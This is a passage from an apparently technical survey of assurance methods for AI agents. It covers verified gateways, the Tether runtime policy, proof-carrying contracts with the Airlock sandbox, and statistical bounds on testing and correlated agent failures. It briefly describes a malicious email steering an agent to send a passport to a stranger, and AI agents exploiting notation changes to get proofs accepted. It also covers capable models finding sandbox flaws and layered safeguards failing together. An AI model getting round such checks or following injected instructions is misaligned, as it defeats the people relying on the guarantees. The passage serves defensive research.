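The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions of which states and events correspond, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the small piece of code that passes actions in. A reviewer still has to read the policy closely. The final theorem, for example, is that each recorded file path starts with the path of the workspace folder, and someone has to confirm that this means the same as being inside the folder.

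### Letting AI agents write the specification and proof

Moon and Varshney did not write all these files by hand. They built a pipeline in which Claude models explore the framework's code and write the specification, the models and the proof:

1. The pipeline maps the agent's workflow and lists what each path through it has to satisfy.
2. It describes the interface between the parts of the workflow.
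3. It writes the safety property, the abstract and operational models and the refinement proof for each path.
4. It tests the result with three automatic checks.
5. Dafny attempts the full verification.
6. If verification fails, a language model classifies the failure.
7. Another step repairs the proof file and sends it back to the checks. It may not change anything else.

The main danger in step 3 is that a language model that can see the code may write a specification that merely describes it. For the gateway, such a specification might be "the gateway forwards exactly the requests that its checking function accepts". Any gateway with a checking function satisfies this, including one whose function accepts everything. Dafny would verify the gateway against this specification, but the proof would not support any claim about the project folder.

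The pipeline therefore puts an information barrier inside step 3. The language model that writes the safety property receives the interface description and a template for the property, but not the code. The pipeline then locks the property before another step reads the code and builds the models, so that step can't weaken the property to fit the code.

Moon and Varshney express this as a result in information theory. Given the interface description, the template and the language model's weights, the property contains no further information about the code. This is true by construction, but the pipeline writes the interface description after exploring the code, so implementation details can still reach the property through that description. Anyone using this method should read the interface description as carefully as the property.

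The researchers tested the barrier by running the pipeline with and without it. For the file-reading agent, whose template already had suitable fields, removing the barrier made little difference. The property picked up a few details from the code but didn't merely restate it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the barrier prevents the failure it was designed for, although two agents are too few to settle the question.

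The barrier mattered more for the document-retrieval agent. This agent may read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. With the barrier in place, the pipeline used the tool-call field to stand for documents, so the rule restricted what the agent could read. Without the barrier, the pipeline left the field empty because the agent's documents were not tool calls. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were ever recorded.

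This empty rule passed all three automatic checks. One check confirms that the files parse and have correct types. Another removes most of the invariant and the proof steps, and a third introduces a plausible mistake into the proof file. Dafny has to reject both altered versions. These checks alter only the proof, so they can't show whether each rule in the policy restricts anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every rule concerns something that can happen in some run. A person could also apply the broken-gateway test to the policy by asking whether an agent that reads a forbidden document would violate it.

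### What a boundary can enforce

A boundary can enforce a property if the framework can check whether it holds from the action, the resulting event and the recorded state. The property must not depend on the meaning of what the model writes.

| Enforceable at the boundary | Not enforceable at the boundary |
|---|---|
| The agent sends data only to approved addresses | A message to an approved address contains no harmful advice |
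| Each payment is below a fixed limit | Each payment is a sensible purchase |
| The agent never deletes a log record | The agent's account of its work is truthful |
| The agent sends nothing after reading the password file | The code that the agent writes is harmless |

The framework could still enforce some rules about content, such as limiting the length of a message or accepting only messages built from fixed templates, because neither requires interpreting the text. But if it used a language model to judge whether a message was harmful, the claim would again include a learned component, and the proof would depend on how well that component worked.

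The guarantees of an enforcement system depend on someone correctly translating people's requirements into a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that people usually state their requirements in ordinary language, and a request such as "don't share anything sensitive" doesn't define which files are sensitive.

The theorem about PocketFlow also assumes that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. For the coding agent, the sandbox has to enforce this. They argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but effect exclusivity is less secure, because a more capable model is more likely to find any flaw in the operating system or the sandbox. They recommend using a sandbox alongside the verified framework, but also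 mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for almost a decade.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", a proof can show that the framework forwards only permitted commands, but it shows little about what a command will do. This problem is hard to avoid for coding agents, because they need to run programs.

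*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network traffic. It monitors the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. A policy written in Lean then determines whether the changes are made permanent or discarded. Because this check happens at run time, it doesn't require a proof for each action. The proofs instead establish properties of the policy, for example that no sequence of actions, however long, can lead to network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

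The policy also tracks where data came from. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into it and tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also transferred its "sensitive" label to the report.

Tether can't always trace how a program used the data it read, so it treats anything the program writes as possibly derived from anything it read earlier, which sometimes blocks harmless work. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. Its trusted base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing software and the translation into abstract actions, which Sistla and colleagues tested with random inputs but did not prove correct.

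*MAGS* (2026) shows how such a translation can fail. Its AI agents write formal descriptions of programs and verify the programs in Dafny. All 100 command-line programs passed verification, but only 82 passed an independent security test. Most of the 18 failures involved privileged access or programs running at the same time, and the formal description had left out some important effects.

Sistla and colleagues do not cover attacks that are harmful only because of what the content means. For example, if an agent writes subtly wrong code to a file it is allowed to change, every abstract action is permitted. They argue that no formal guardrail could block such attacks without making the agent less useful. A safety case that claims the code is harmless therefore needs evidence about the model or the code itself.

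## Requiring a proof for every action an agent takes

PocketFlow and Tether apply a fixed policy to whatever an agent requests, so someone has to show in advance that everything the policy permits is safe. Alternatively, the people who deploy the agent can state only what must remain true and require the agent to prove that each action keeps it true. A checker examines the proof before the action runs.

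### Programs that arrive with a proof

The idea comes from operating systems research. An application runs faster if part of it runs inside the kernel, but a fault there can damage the whole system. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the kernel publish a safety policy and accept a program only if it arrived with a formal proof that it obeyed the policy. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method:

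1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
2. The program's producer computes a verification condition, a logical statement whose truth ensures that the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves this statement and sends the proof with the program.
4. The recipient computes the verification condition again and checks that the proof establishes it. It can then run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

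The computation works backwards through the program. For an instruction that reads from memory, the condition is that the program is allowed to read that address and that whatever the next instruction requires will be true once the value has been loaded. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. Because the routine contains a loop, its producer also has to supply an invariant, in this case that one register always holds a list and another an integer.

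The recipient has to trust only its policy and a small checker. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

*Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* applied the method to mobile agents, programs that travel between computers. The producer of such an agent could prove its code safe before sending it, because the code was fixed. An AI model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no finished program to prove safe in advance. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) borrowed the idea to check AI agents that repair data pipelines. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) argued that no agent action should run until a formal check has shown it is safe.

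### One proof for each tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a separate proof for every tool call. Its contracts are agreements between people or organisations, rather than pairs of assumptions and guarantees that describe components.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent, which it can't inspect, to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses must hold at every instant:

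- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR to travel, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The family also puts 300 EUR in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives this money when its agent proves that the goal has been met. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first.

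The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that also holds the escrow and the passport. It can affect the outside world only through the tools that the contract lists. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both parties can use remote attestation, a way of confirming from a distance which software a machine is running. A tool call has five steps:

1. The Airlock publishes a view, the part of its current record that the agent may see. The passport's contents are not in it.
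2. The agent chooses a call, such as booking a hotel for up to 900 EUR, and supplies a proof. It can write the proof itself or get it from another program.
3. The Airlock works out the exact statement that the proof must establish, called the obligation. It derives this from the clauses, the view and a model of what the tool can do.
4. The proof checker, which is Lean's kernel in this implementation, accepts or rejects the proof.
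5. If the checker accepts, the Airlock runs the call and records the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message.

If the agent could write the obligation, it could prove something irrelevant. For the same reason, comparator checks a contractor's theorem against a trusted statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited changes to notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs.

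For the formal definition, let s be a state of the record, and let C(s) mean that all the clauses hold in s. The tool's model is a relation D. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. This includes states in the middle of the call and states after a failure. The obligation for a call with input i and view v is:

```
For every state s in which the contract is active,
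View(s) = v and C(s):
    (1) D(i, s, s′) for at least one state s′, and
    (2) C(s′) for every state s′ with D(i, s, s′)
```

Condition 2 requires the clauses to hold whatever happens during the call. Condition 1 rules out a vacuous proof, since a model that allowed no states would satisfy condition 2 automatically. The agent may not know which state the system is in, so its proof has to cover every compliant state that matches the view.

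### The travel budget in numbers

When the agent asks to spend up to q EUR, the Airlock's ledger already shows a total of b EUR in commitments. The model allows the ledger to stay at b or rise to b + q. The total b is already within the limit, so the budget part of the obligation reduces to b + q ≤ 2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues' agent books its first night for 900 EUR. With suitable hotels and example prices for the other nights, the session might continue like this:

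| Request | Already committed | Statement to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1, up to 900 EUR | 0 | 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 | True, so the booking can run |
| Night 2, up to 500 EUR | 900 | 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000 | True, so the booking can run |
| Night 3, up to 700 EUR | 1,400 | 1,400 + 700 ≤ 2,000 | False, so the Airlock rejects it |
| Night 3, up to 500 EUR | 1,400 | 1,400 + 500 ≤ 2,000 | True, so the booking can run |

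No valid proof of the third statement exists, because 2,100 is more than 2,000. The Airlock's check doesn't depend on why the agent wanted the room. In the original example, the agent also tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and a malicious email leads it to try sending the passport to a stranger. Both attempts fail because the hotel has no qualifying rating and the stranger is not the consulate.

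The view affects what the agent can prove. If the view left out the running total, the agent would know only that b is at most 2,000. Since b could already be 2,000, the agent could not prove that any further payment was safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with a fixed limit of 600 EUR per night. That limit keeps the trip within budget, but it rejects the 900 EUR booking even though the total of 900 + 500 + 500 = 1,900 EUR is also within budget. They also prove that any rule that uses the same information and permits only safe calls will permit only calls whose obligations are true.

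The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a better rule could check b + q ≤ 2,000 directly and permit exactly the same payments without requiring proofs. Proofs are more useful when no program can decide every obligation, or when nobody has worked out the exact rule. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this, but a simple program could check every clause in the travel contract.

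### Keeping the clauses true between calls

Prices can change and deadlines can approach while the agent prepares a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step between the agent's calls. Depending on the contract, this step may wait, correct a problem or end the contract.

Each request identifies the view its proof is based on and specifies how many control steps may pass before the call runs. The proof has to cover every state that those steps could produce. It expires if more steps pass than the request allows or if another call runs first. The agent therefore can't commit another 500 EUR and then use an old proof that assumed a total of 900 EUR.

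Control also has to keep enough in reserve to stop safely. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100 EUR. The jobs cost up to 2 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The clause has to reserve 10 EUR for stopping, so the bill can't exceed 90 EUR while the jobs run normally. If control waits one minute at a time, it has to stop the jobs once the bill is above 88 EUR.

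### The commitment and completion theorems

The commitment theorem states that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, even in the middle of a call. In its four hypotheses, E(i, s, s′) means that the real system can reach state s′ during a call with input i that starts in state s.

| Hypothesis | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true | If the checker accepts a proof of Φ, then Φ |
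| Coverage | Wherever a tool's model allows a call, it includes every state that the real call can reach | If condition 1 holds at s and E(i, s, s′), then D(i, s, s′) |
| Control | The control step starts the contract only in a compliant state and then keeps it compliant | If s is inactive, s′ is active and Dctrl(s, s′), then C(s′). If s is active and C(s), conditions 1 and 2 hold for control at s |
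| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its algorithm and runs only the exact call whose proof it accepted | Stated as requirements on the algorithm |

Dctrl is the model of the control step, and it must also allow at least one outcome from every inactive state. If s(τ) is the state at time τ, the conclusion is:

```
For every sequence of requests and proofs:
    C(s(τ)) at every instant τ from the start of the contract
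    until it closes
```

The proof is by induction over the operations, which are control steps and tool calls. Under the control hypothesis, the contract starts in a compliant state and later control steps preserve compliance. A tool call runs only after the checker has accepted a proof of its obligation. Because the checker is sound, the obligation is true, so every state in the model satisfies the clauses. By coverage, so does every state that the real call can reach, and the next operation therefore starts in a compliant state.

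The completion theorem is about how a contract ends. It uses the same hypotheses and adds some conditions on the contract's design. The settlement tool must require the goal, control must end the contract exactly when it finds an agreed reason, and nothing else may change the contract's status. A contract can then end in at most one of three ways:

- It is void because the starting conditions did not hold. No agent call ever runs.
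- It settles. If settlement starts at time τ, then Goal(s(τ)), meaning that the goal held at that moment.
- It terminates because the control step found an agreed reason, such as a refused visa.

For the travel contract, Goal(s) means the record contains a confirmed booking for each of nights 1, 2 and 3 and shows the visa as granted. When the agent proves this, the Airlock can settle without further approval from the family. The family therefore can't withhold the escrow after the work is done, and the agency can't collect it early.

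The theorem allows a contract that never ends. If the contract has a deadline clause, settlement or termination must start by that deadline, but nothing guarantees that the agent will make any progress, since that would be a liveness property. An agent that never submits a valid proof breaks no clause, and the family gets its escrow back at the deadline.

The agent contributes only requests and proofs, and the theorems cover every possible sequence of these, so they need no hypotheses about the agent's intentions or ability. A sound checker rejects any false proofs that a hostile agent submits.

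Coverage still depends indirectly on what the agent can reach. If the agent could delete ledger entries by some other route while a payment was running, the real system could enter states that the payment tool's model leaves out. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add an isolation hypothesis, which requires that the agent affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs. Engineers can then establish coverage with no agent present and apply the result to any agent.

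Isolation has the same role here as effect exclusivity in the PocketFlow theorem. As agents become more capable, the evidence for isolation is open to the same doubt.

### From the ledger to real charges

The commitment theorem concerns the Airlock's record, but the family cares about what it actually pays. Let w be a state of the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the record s describes w correctly. Two further conditions connect the record to the world:

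```
Fidelity:  If ρ(w, s), and a permitted operation can lead from
           (w, s) to (w′, s′), then ρ(w′, s′).
Adequacy:  If ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w).
```

Coverage means that the record changes only in ways the model allows. Fidelity means that the record describes the world correctly when the contract starts and continues to do so. Adequacy means that the clauses are strong enough to give the protection the parties specified.

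To keep its record correct, the Airlock enters 900 EUR in the ledger before it asks the payment provider to issue a payment instruction, such as a single-use card with a 900 EUR limit. If it waited for a receipt, the hotel might charge the card before the ledger showed the expense, and the agent could commit the same money twice. For each instruction, the correspondence is:

```
amount charged ≤ limit issued by the provider ≤ amount in the ledger
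```

Adding up all the instructions shows that the total charged is at most the ledger total. The clause keeps the ledger total at or below 2,000 EUR, so adequacy follows by arithmetic.

This argument assumes that the provider enforces its limits. Suppose the provider lets each charge exceed its limit by 40 EUR. After bookings of 900, 500 and 500 EUR, the ledger would show 1,900 EUR, but the family could pay 2,020 EUR. Every proof would still be valid, and every clause still true of the record. If the provider's tolerance is known, the Airlock has to include it in the ledger. The entries would then be 940, 540 and 540 EUR, and the Airlock would reject the third booking.

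Hotel confirmations show why the meaning of a record matters. If the hotel later cancels, it is still true that the booking service issued a confirmation, but the hotel is no longer holding a room. A goal that requires a room therefore depends on the hotel's commitment to hold it, and checking that the confirmation came from the booking service is not enough.

### Reusing guarantees

Proving coverage and fidelity again for every contract would repeat a lot of work. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore package tools as capability modules. A module contains a description of part of the world, the records about it, the correspondence between them, and the tools that act on it. It also has an idle tool, which models what can change while nobody is using the other tools. In a payment module, for example, the idle tool includes the possibility that hotels charge earlier payment instructions.

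Developers can prove coverage and fidelity for each module separately. When a contract combines payments and bookings, each booking call runs alongside the payment module's idle tool. Coverage and fidelity carry over to the combined system if the modules are compatible, meaning that running their tools together causes only changes that each module already allows for. For example, the payment module allows for a hotel charging an earlier instruction during a new booking, but not for a booking routine that lowers amounts in the payment ledger. Checking compatibility resembles matching one component's guarantee with another's assumption.

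A payment module can serve contracts with different budgets without new proofs of its own coverage and fidelity. Engineers still have to check each combination for compatibility, and each contract needs its own clauses, control step and argument for adequacy. For instance, if a family uses two payment providers, each ledger limits only the charges from one provider, so the contract needs a clause that limits the total. The theorem about combining modules requires each module's parts of the record and the world to be separate from those of the others. Ciliberto and colleagues mention methods for shared resources but do not develop them.

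### Assigning the remaining assumptions

The theorems leave assumptions about software, services and people. Ciliberto and colleagues arrange them as a safety case that records how the parties deal with each one. A condition may have a proof, a named party responsible for maintaining it, or measures such as testing that reduce the risk of failure. The parties may also accept a risk. For the travel budget, an outline with example roles might look like this:

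```
Claim: The agent's bookings never cost the family more than 2,000 EUR.
|
|-- The proof checker is sound.
|       Responsible: the checker's developers
|-- The control step keeps the clauses true.
|       Proof, checked before the contract starts
|-- The Airlock follows its algorithm and isolates the agent.
|       Responsible: the Airlock's provider
|-- The payment module has coverage and fidelity.
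|   |-- Its routine records each instruction before sending it.
|   |       Proof, from the routine's developer
|   |-- The provider accepts only instructions sent with the
|   |   Airlock's credentials.
|   |       Responsible: the payment provider
|   `-- No charge exceeds its instruction's limit.
|           Responsible: the payment provider
`-- The clauses are adequate.
    |-- The ledger limit implies the spending limit.
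    |       Proof
    `-- The spending limit covers what the family wants protected.
            Accepted risk: the family and the agency
```

This two-layer safety case makes the effects of a change easier to trace. Suppose the payment provider starts accepting instructions confirmed through a phone app, without the Airlock's credentials. The ledger may then miss some instructions, so the payment module loses fidelity. Every contract that uses this module with this provider loses support for its cost claim and needs review. A contract that only sends documents would normally be unaffected.

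The module's proofs are still valid, but they no longer support the cost claim because one of their assumptions is now false. The safety case shows which contracts to review, but someone still has to learn of the provider's change.

Naming a responsible party doesn't show that a condition is true. If the provider agrees to refund overcharges, the family has a remedy after a failure, but the theorem requires that no overcharges occur. The safety case therefore still needs evidence that the provider enforces its limits.

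### What remains untested

Ciliberto and colleagues have published definitions and checked proofs in Lean 4, along with an implementation of the Airlock. Their paper does not list which theorems Lean has checked, but refers readers to the code repository, which matches the proofs to the results. Anyone who cites the completion theorem in a safety case should confirm in the repository that it has a checked proof. The Lean proofs can't establish that a payment provider respects its limits, that a particular sandbox isolates the agent, or that the clauses express what the parties want.

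The paper has no performance figures, so we don't know how long agents take to find the proofs, how many requests expire before they do, or how much harmless work the Airlock blocks. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring these, along with the total cost and the share of tasks completed. They want completed tasks reported alongside violations and rejections, because a system that rejected everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

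Lean's existing tools can handle simple budget sums, but no general procedure can decide every possible obligation. A safe action can't run if the agent fails to find a proof in time.

The theorems cover one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources, and agents that hire subcontractors, to a second paper.

They also stress how hard it is to write the right clauses. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. The agent could then supply a proof for every call and reach the goal, yet leave the family with a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, AI systems that would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for useless outcomes the contract would allow before anyone signs.

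The hotel clause has weaker support than the budget clause, even though the Airlock enforces both in the same way. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that judges photos and reviews using a fixed prompt. A proof can establish that the record contains a rating of at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. The Airlock keeps the first rating, so the agent can't repeat the question until it gets a better answer. A hotel could still write its description to win a high rating from the model.

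## Combining component claims that hold only with some probability

People can test the AI model that rates hotels for the travel contract, but they can't prove it correct. They might find that its ratings agree with inspectors' reports for 97 hotels out of 100. Many claims about AI components are success rates like this one, because for most tasks nobody can write down which outputs are right for every input, and the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Ordinary software can need such claims too. The evidence for the coding agent's sandbox comes from tests, so it supports only the claim that the sandbox rarely fails.

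A probabilistic claim about a component contains two numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%. The 99.9% describes how often the system works, and the 95% describes how well the evidence supports that figure.

### What tests without failures can support

Let p be the probability that the sandbox fails on a randomly chosen attempt to get around it. If the attempts are independent, the sandbox passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives such a record a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

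```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

After n tests with no failures, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is about 1% for 300 tests and 0.1% for 3,000, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines what developers can conclude from testing models on collections of harmful requests. If a model passes all 520 requests in AdvBench, the result supports an upper bound of about 0.6% on its failure rate. That bound is useful for harms that an unsafe model would produce often, but Kaur finds current test collections too small by several orders of magnitude for rare catastrophic harms.

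Skilled testers can provide more evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose a team would break an unsafe sandbox 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break the sandbox, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests. But the 90% and 10% figures are claims about the testers that also need support.

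The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand slight variations on one request are not independent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that the test cases a team already has often don't follow the distribution of real use. Attackers make this mismatch worse because they choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random.

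Published results can be hard to interpret for the same reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines cases in which developers reported zero or almost zero dangerous outcomes. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a report on Google's Gemini used 5 to 30 attempts per task. None of these counts can be used directly as n. A reported 0% without any count is even weaker evidence, because rounding could hide a failure.

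A small sample with a few failures may not show whether an agent meets a required pass rate. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent passes 45 of 50 runs and needs a pass rate of at least 85%. The 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the right verdict is "inconclusive".

Teams can also mislead themselves by checking the results after every test and stopping when they look good. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a method that allows for checking after every test. To show that an agent's success rate is above 80%, a team could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. If the chance of success on each test is at most 80%, whatever the earlier results, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most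 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20. Without failures this takes 26 tests, compared with 14 for a team that fixes the number of tests in advance.

These bounds concern failures that the tests can detect. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the probability that the next session contains a type of failure that no tester has seen yet. This bound also stays valid no matter when testing stops. The demonstration used recorded sessions of AI agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. The bound can't cover types of failure that arise only in situations the tests never sample.

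### When every component has to work

Suppose a claim needs all of its components to work, as Goal 1 needs both the gateway and the sandbox. Let component i fail with probability f_i. If the failures are independent, the probability that all m components work is the product of their success rates:

```
(1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)
```

Without independence, the product may be wrong, but a simpler argument gives a guaranteed minimum. The probability that at least one component fails is at most f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m, because this sum counts every session with a failure at least once. The probability that all of them work is therefore at least:

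```
max(0, 1 − (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m))
```

If ten components each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all ten work in about 35% of sessions (0.9^10). Without independence, the guaranteed minimum is 0. This can happen if a different component fails in each of ten sessions, so that every component works 90% of the time but no session succeeds.

If three component claims each hold with 99% probability, the probability that all three hold is 97.03% assuming independence, and at least 97% without that assumption. The difference is so small that a safety case can leave the assumption out. The two results are close whenever the failure rates add up to a small number.

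Engineers also need to combine the confidence levels. If they have 95% confidence in each of three bounds on failure rates, the chance that at least one bound is wrong may be as high as 15%. To have 95% confidence in all three together, they can allow each bound a 1.67% chance of error. Showing a failure rate of at most 1% then takes 408 tests without a failure for each component, up from 299.

### When layers back each other up

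Backup layers follow the opposite rule, because the system fails only if all of them fail. Suppose three layers of protection each miss 1% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they all miss the same actions, the probability is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher even though each layer's miss rate is the same.

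A small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of using several layers. Suppose that multiplying the layers' failure rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, but one harmful action in a thousand is in a format that none of them can read. Even if the layers are otherwise independent, they will all fail on at least one harmful action in a thousand, a thousand times the calculated rate.

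Developers such as OpenAI often protect their models with several layers of safeguards. A developer needs about 300 tests per layer to show that each of three layers fails at most 1% of the time. Showing directly that the combination fails at most once in a million takes about three million tests of the layers together. Multiplying the three rates gives the same figure without those tests, but only by assuming that the layers fail independently. Without evidence about joint failures, a safety case can claim only the failure rate of its best layer.

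Tests of dangerous abilities can run into the same problem. Evaluators often divide a harmful task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that, even if the agent fails every test, multiplying the small success rates that remain possible can understate its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose some hidden condition holds in 1% of an agent's campaigns, and the agent passes every milestone when it holds and none when it doesn't. With two milestones, tests from fresh starts would give a success rate of 1% at each. Multiplying those rates gives 0.01%, but the agent passes both milestones in 1% of campaigns.

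Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive a bound that doesn't assume independence but requires a stronger condition: at each milestone, the agent's chance of passing must stay below the tested rate whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Evaluators can't check this with the tests. The bound also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In one example, the agent fails ten tests at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want at most a 1% chance that it completes the task. This record supports 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

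### Whether AI agents fail together

The contracts in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* contain some rules that an agent may never break and others that it may break briefly if it recovers within a set number of steps. An agent satisfies its contract with probability p, measured over a whole session. Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for passing work from one agent to another, and a fifth for calculating probabilities. In this example, a coding agent hands a change to a second agent that tests it:

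| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Interface compatibility | The second agent accepts the type of output that the first produces | The tester can read the format of the change |
| C2: Assumption discharge | The first agent's guarantee and the rule for the handoff imply what the second agent assumes | The change applies to the current version of the project |
| C3: Governance consistency | The first agent's policy allows nothing that the second's prohibits | The coding agent may not use a tool that the tester's rules ban |
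| C4: Recovery independence | After the first agent recovers from a minor violation, the second agent's assumptions still hold | A corrected change still applies to the current version |
| C5: Conditional independence | Given a valid handoff, the second agent is equally likely to keep its contract whether or not the first kept its own | Mistakes by the coding agent don't make mistakes by the tester more likely |

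The first four conditions are enough for the deterministic theorem, which resembles matching assumptions with guarantees in ordinary contracts. If C5 also holds, the pair satisfies both contracts with probability at least p_A × p_B × p_h, where p_h is the probability that the handoff is valid. An earlier paper on these contracts assumed C5 without testing it.

If C5 fails, the direction of the error depends on how the system uses the agents. For two agents, the probability that both succeed equals the product of their success probabilities plus their covariance, which measures how far they succeed and fail together. The probability that both fail equals the product of their failure probabilities plus the same covariance. When the agents tend to fail together, multiplication therefore underestimates the reliability of a pipeline, which needs both to succeed, and overestimates that of a pair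 of backups, which needs only one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this in 18,000 missions with two agents in sequence. They fixed their main hypotheses and sample sizes in advance. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the results, so no AI judge could introduce errors of its own. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a Google model, in 6,000 missions each:

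| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 39% | 37% | 36% | 15% | about 780 |
| Ministral 8B | 39% | 51% | 38% | 20% | about 130 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38% | 37% | 33% | 14% | about 110 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. When both agents ran Mistral Small, they failed together in 90% of the missions in which either failed. Both succeeded in about 60% of missions, while multiplying their separate success rates gives 38%. A pipeline that needed both agents would therefore have succeeded more often than multiplication predicts, but the second agent would seldom have helped as a backup.

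Some of this effect could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's work harder. But the effect also appeared in two other arrangements, where agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output.

Using a different model reduced the association in all three arrangements. Choosing that model from a different company had no consistent further effect, so the prediction that dependence would fall in three steps failed. With only one substitute from each company, the experiment can't show whether diversity of suppliers matters in general. The substitutes also differed in ability, so it is hard to separate shared blind spots from differences in ability. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data, because the measure they had registered is sensitive to how often each agent fails.

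The association between entirely different models is still very strong, and task difficulty may explain part of it. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never cause a failure, while each agent independently fails 20% of the hard ones. Each agent then fails on 10% of all tasks, but both fail on 2%, twice the 1% you get by multiplying their failure rates. Switching to a model from another supplier doesn't remove this part of the association if the same tasks are hard for every model.

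These were small models that failed more than a third of the time. In a smaller test, the first agent ran xAI's Grok 4.5 and failed only 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent also failed all 33. If their failures were independent, both agents would have failed on about two missions. Better models fail less often, but this result gives no reason to think their remaining failures are independent.

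### A bound from measured joint results

The best way to account for dependence between components is to run the whole system and count its successes, because the count already reflects that dependence. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this wherever possible. When a team has only run parts of the system together, it uses those partial results to bound the whole system's success rate.

Suppose three components each work in 60% of sessions, and each pair works together in 46.5% of sessions. Component 1 then works with component 2 in 46.5% of sessions and with component 3 in 46.5%. Both groups of sessions fall within the 60% where component 1 works, so they must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all sessions. All three components work in that overlap. The individual rates alone would not guarantee that all three ever work together, because the failure rates add up to 120%.

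For larger systems, a computer can search for the worst case:

```
Minimise:   the probability that all components succeed
Over:       every joint pattern of successes and failures
            that agrees with the measured rates,
            allowing for sampling error in each rate
```

The minimum is a valid lower bound at the stated confidence, because the true pattern is one of the candidates unless sampling error has left a rate outside its interval. The missions must be independent of each other, but the components need not be. No higher bound can be derived from the same rates, because some pattern consistent with them attains the minimum.

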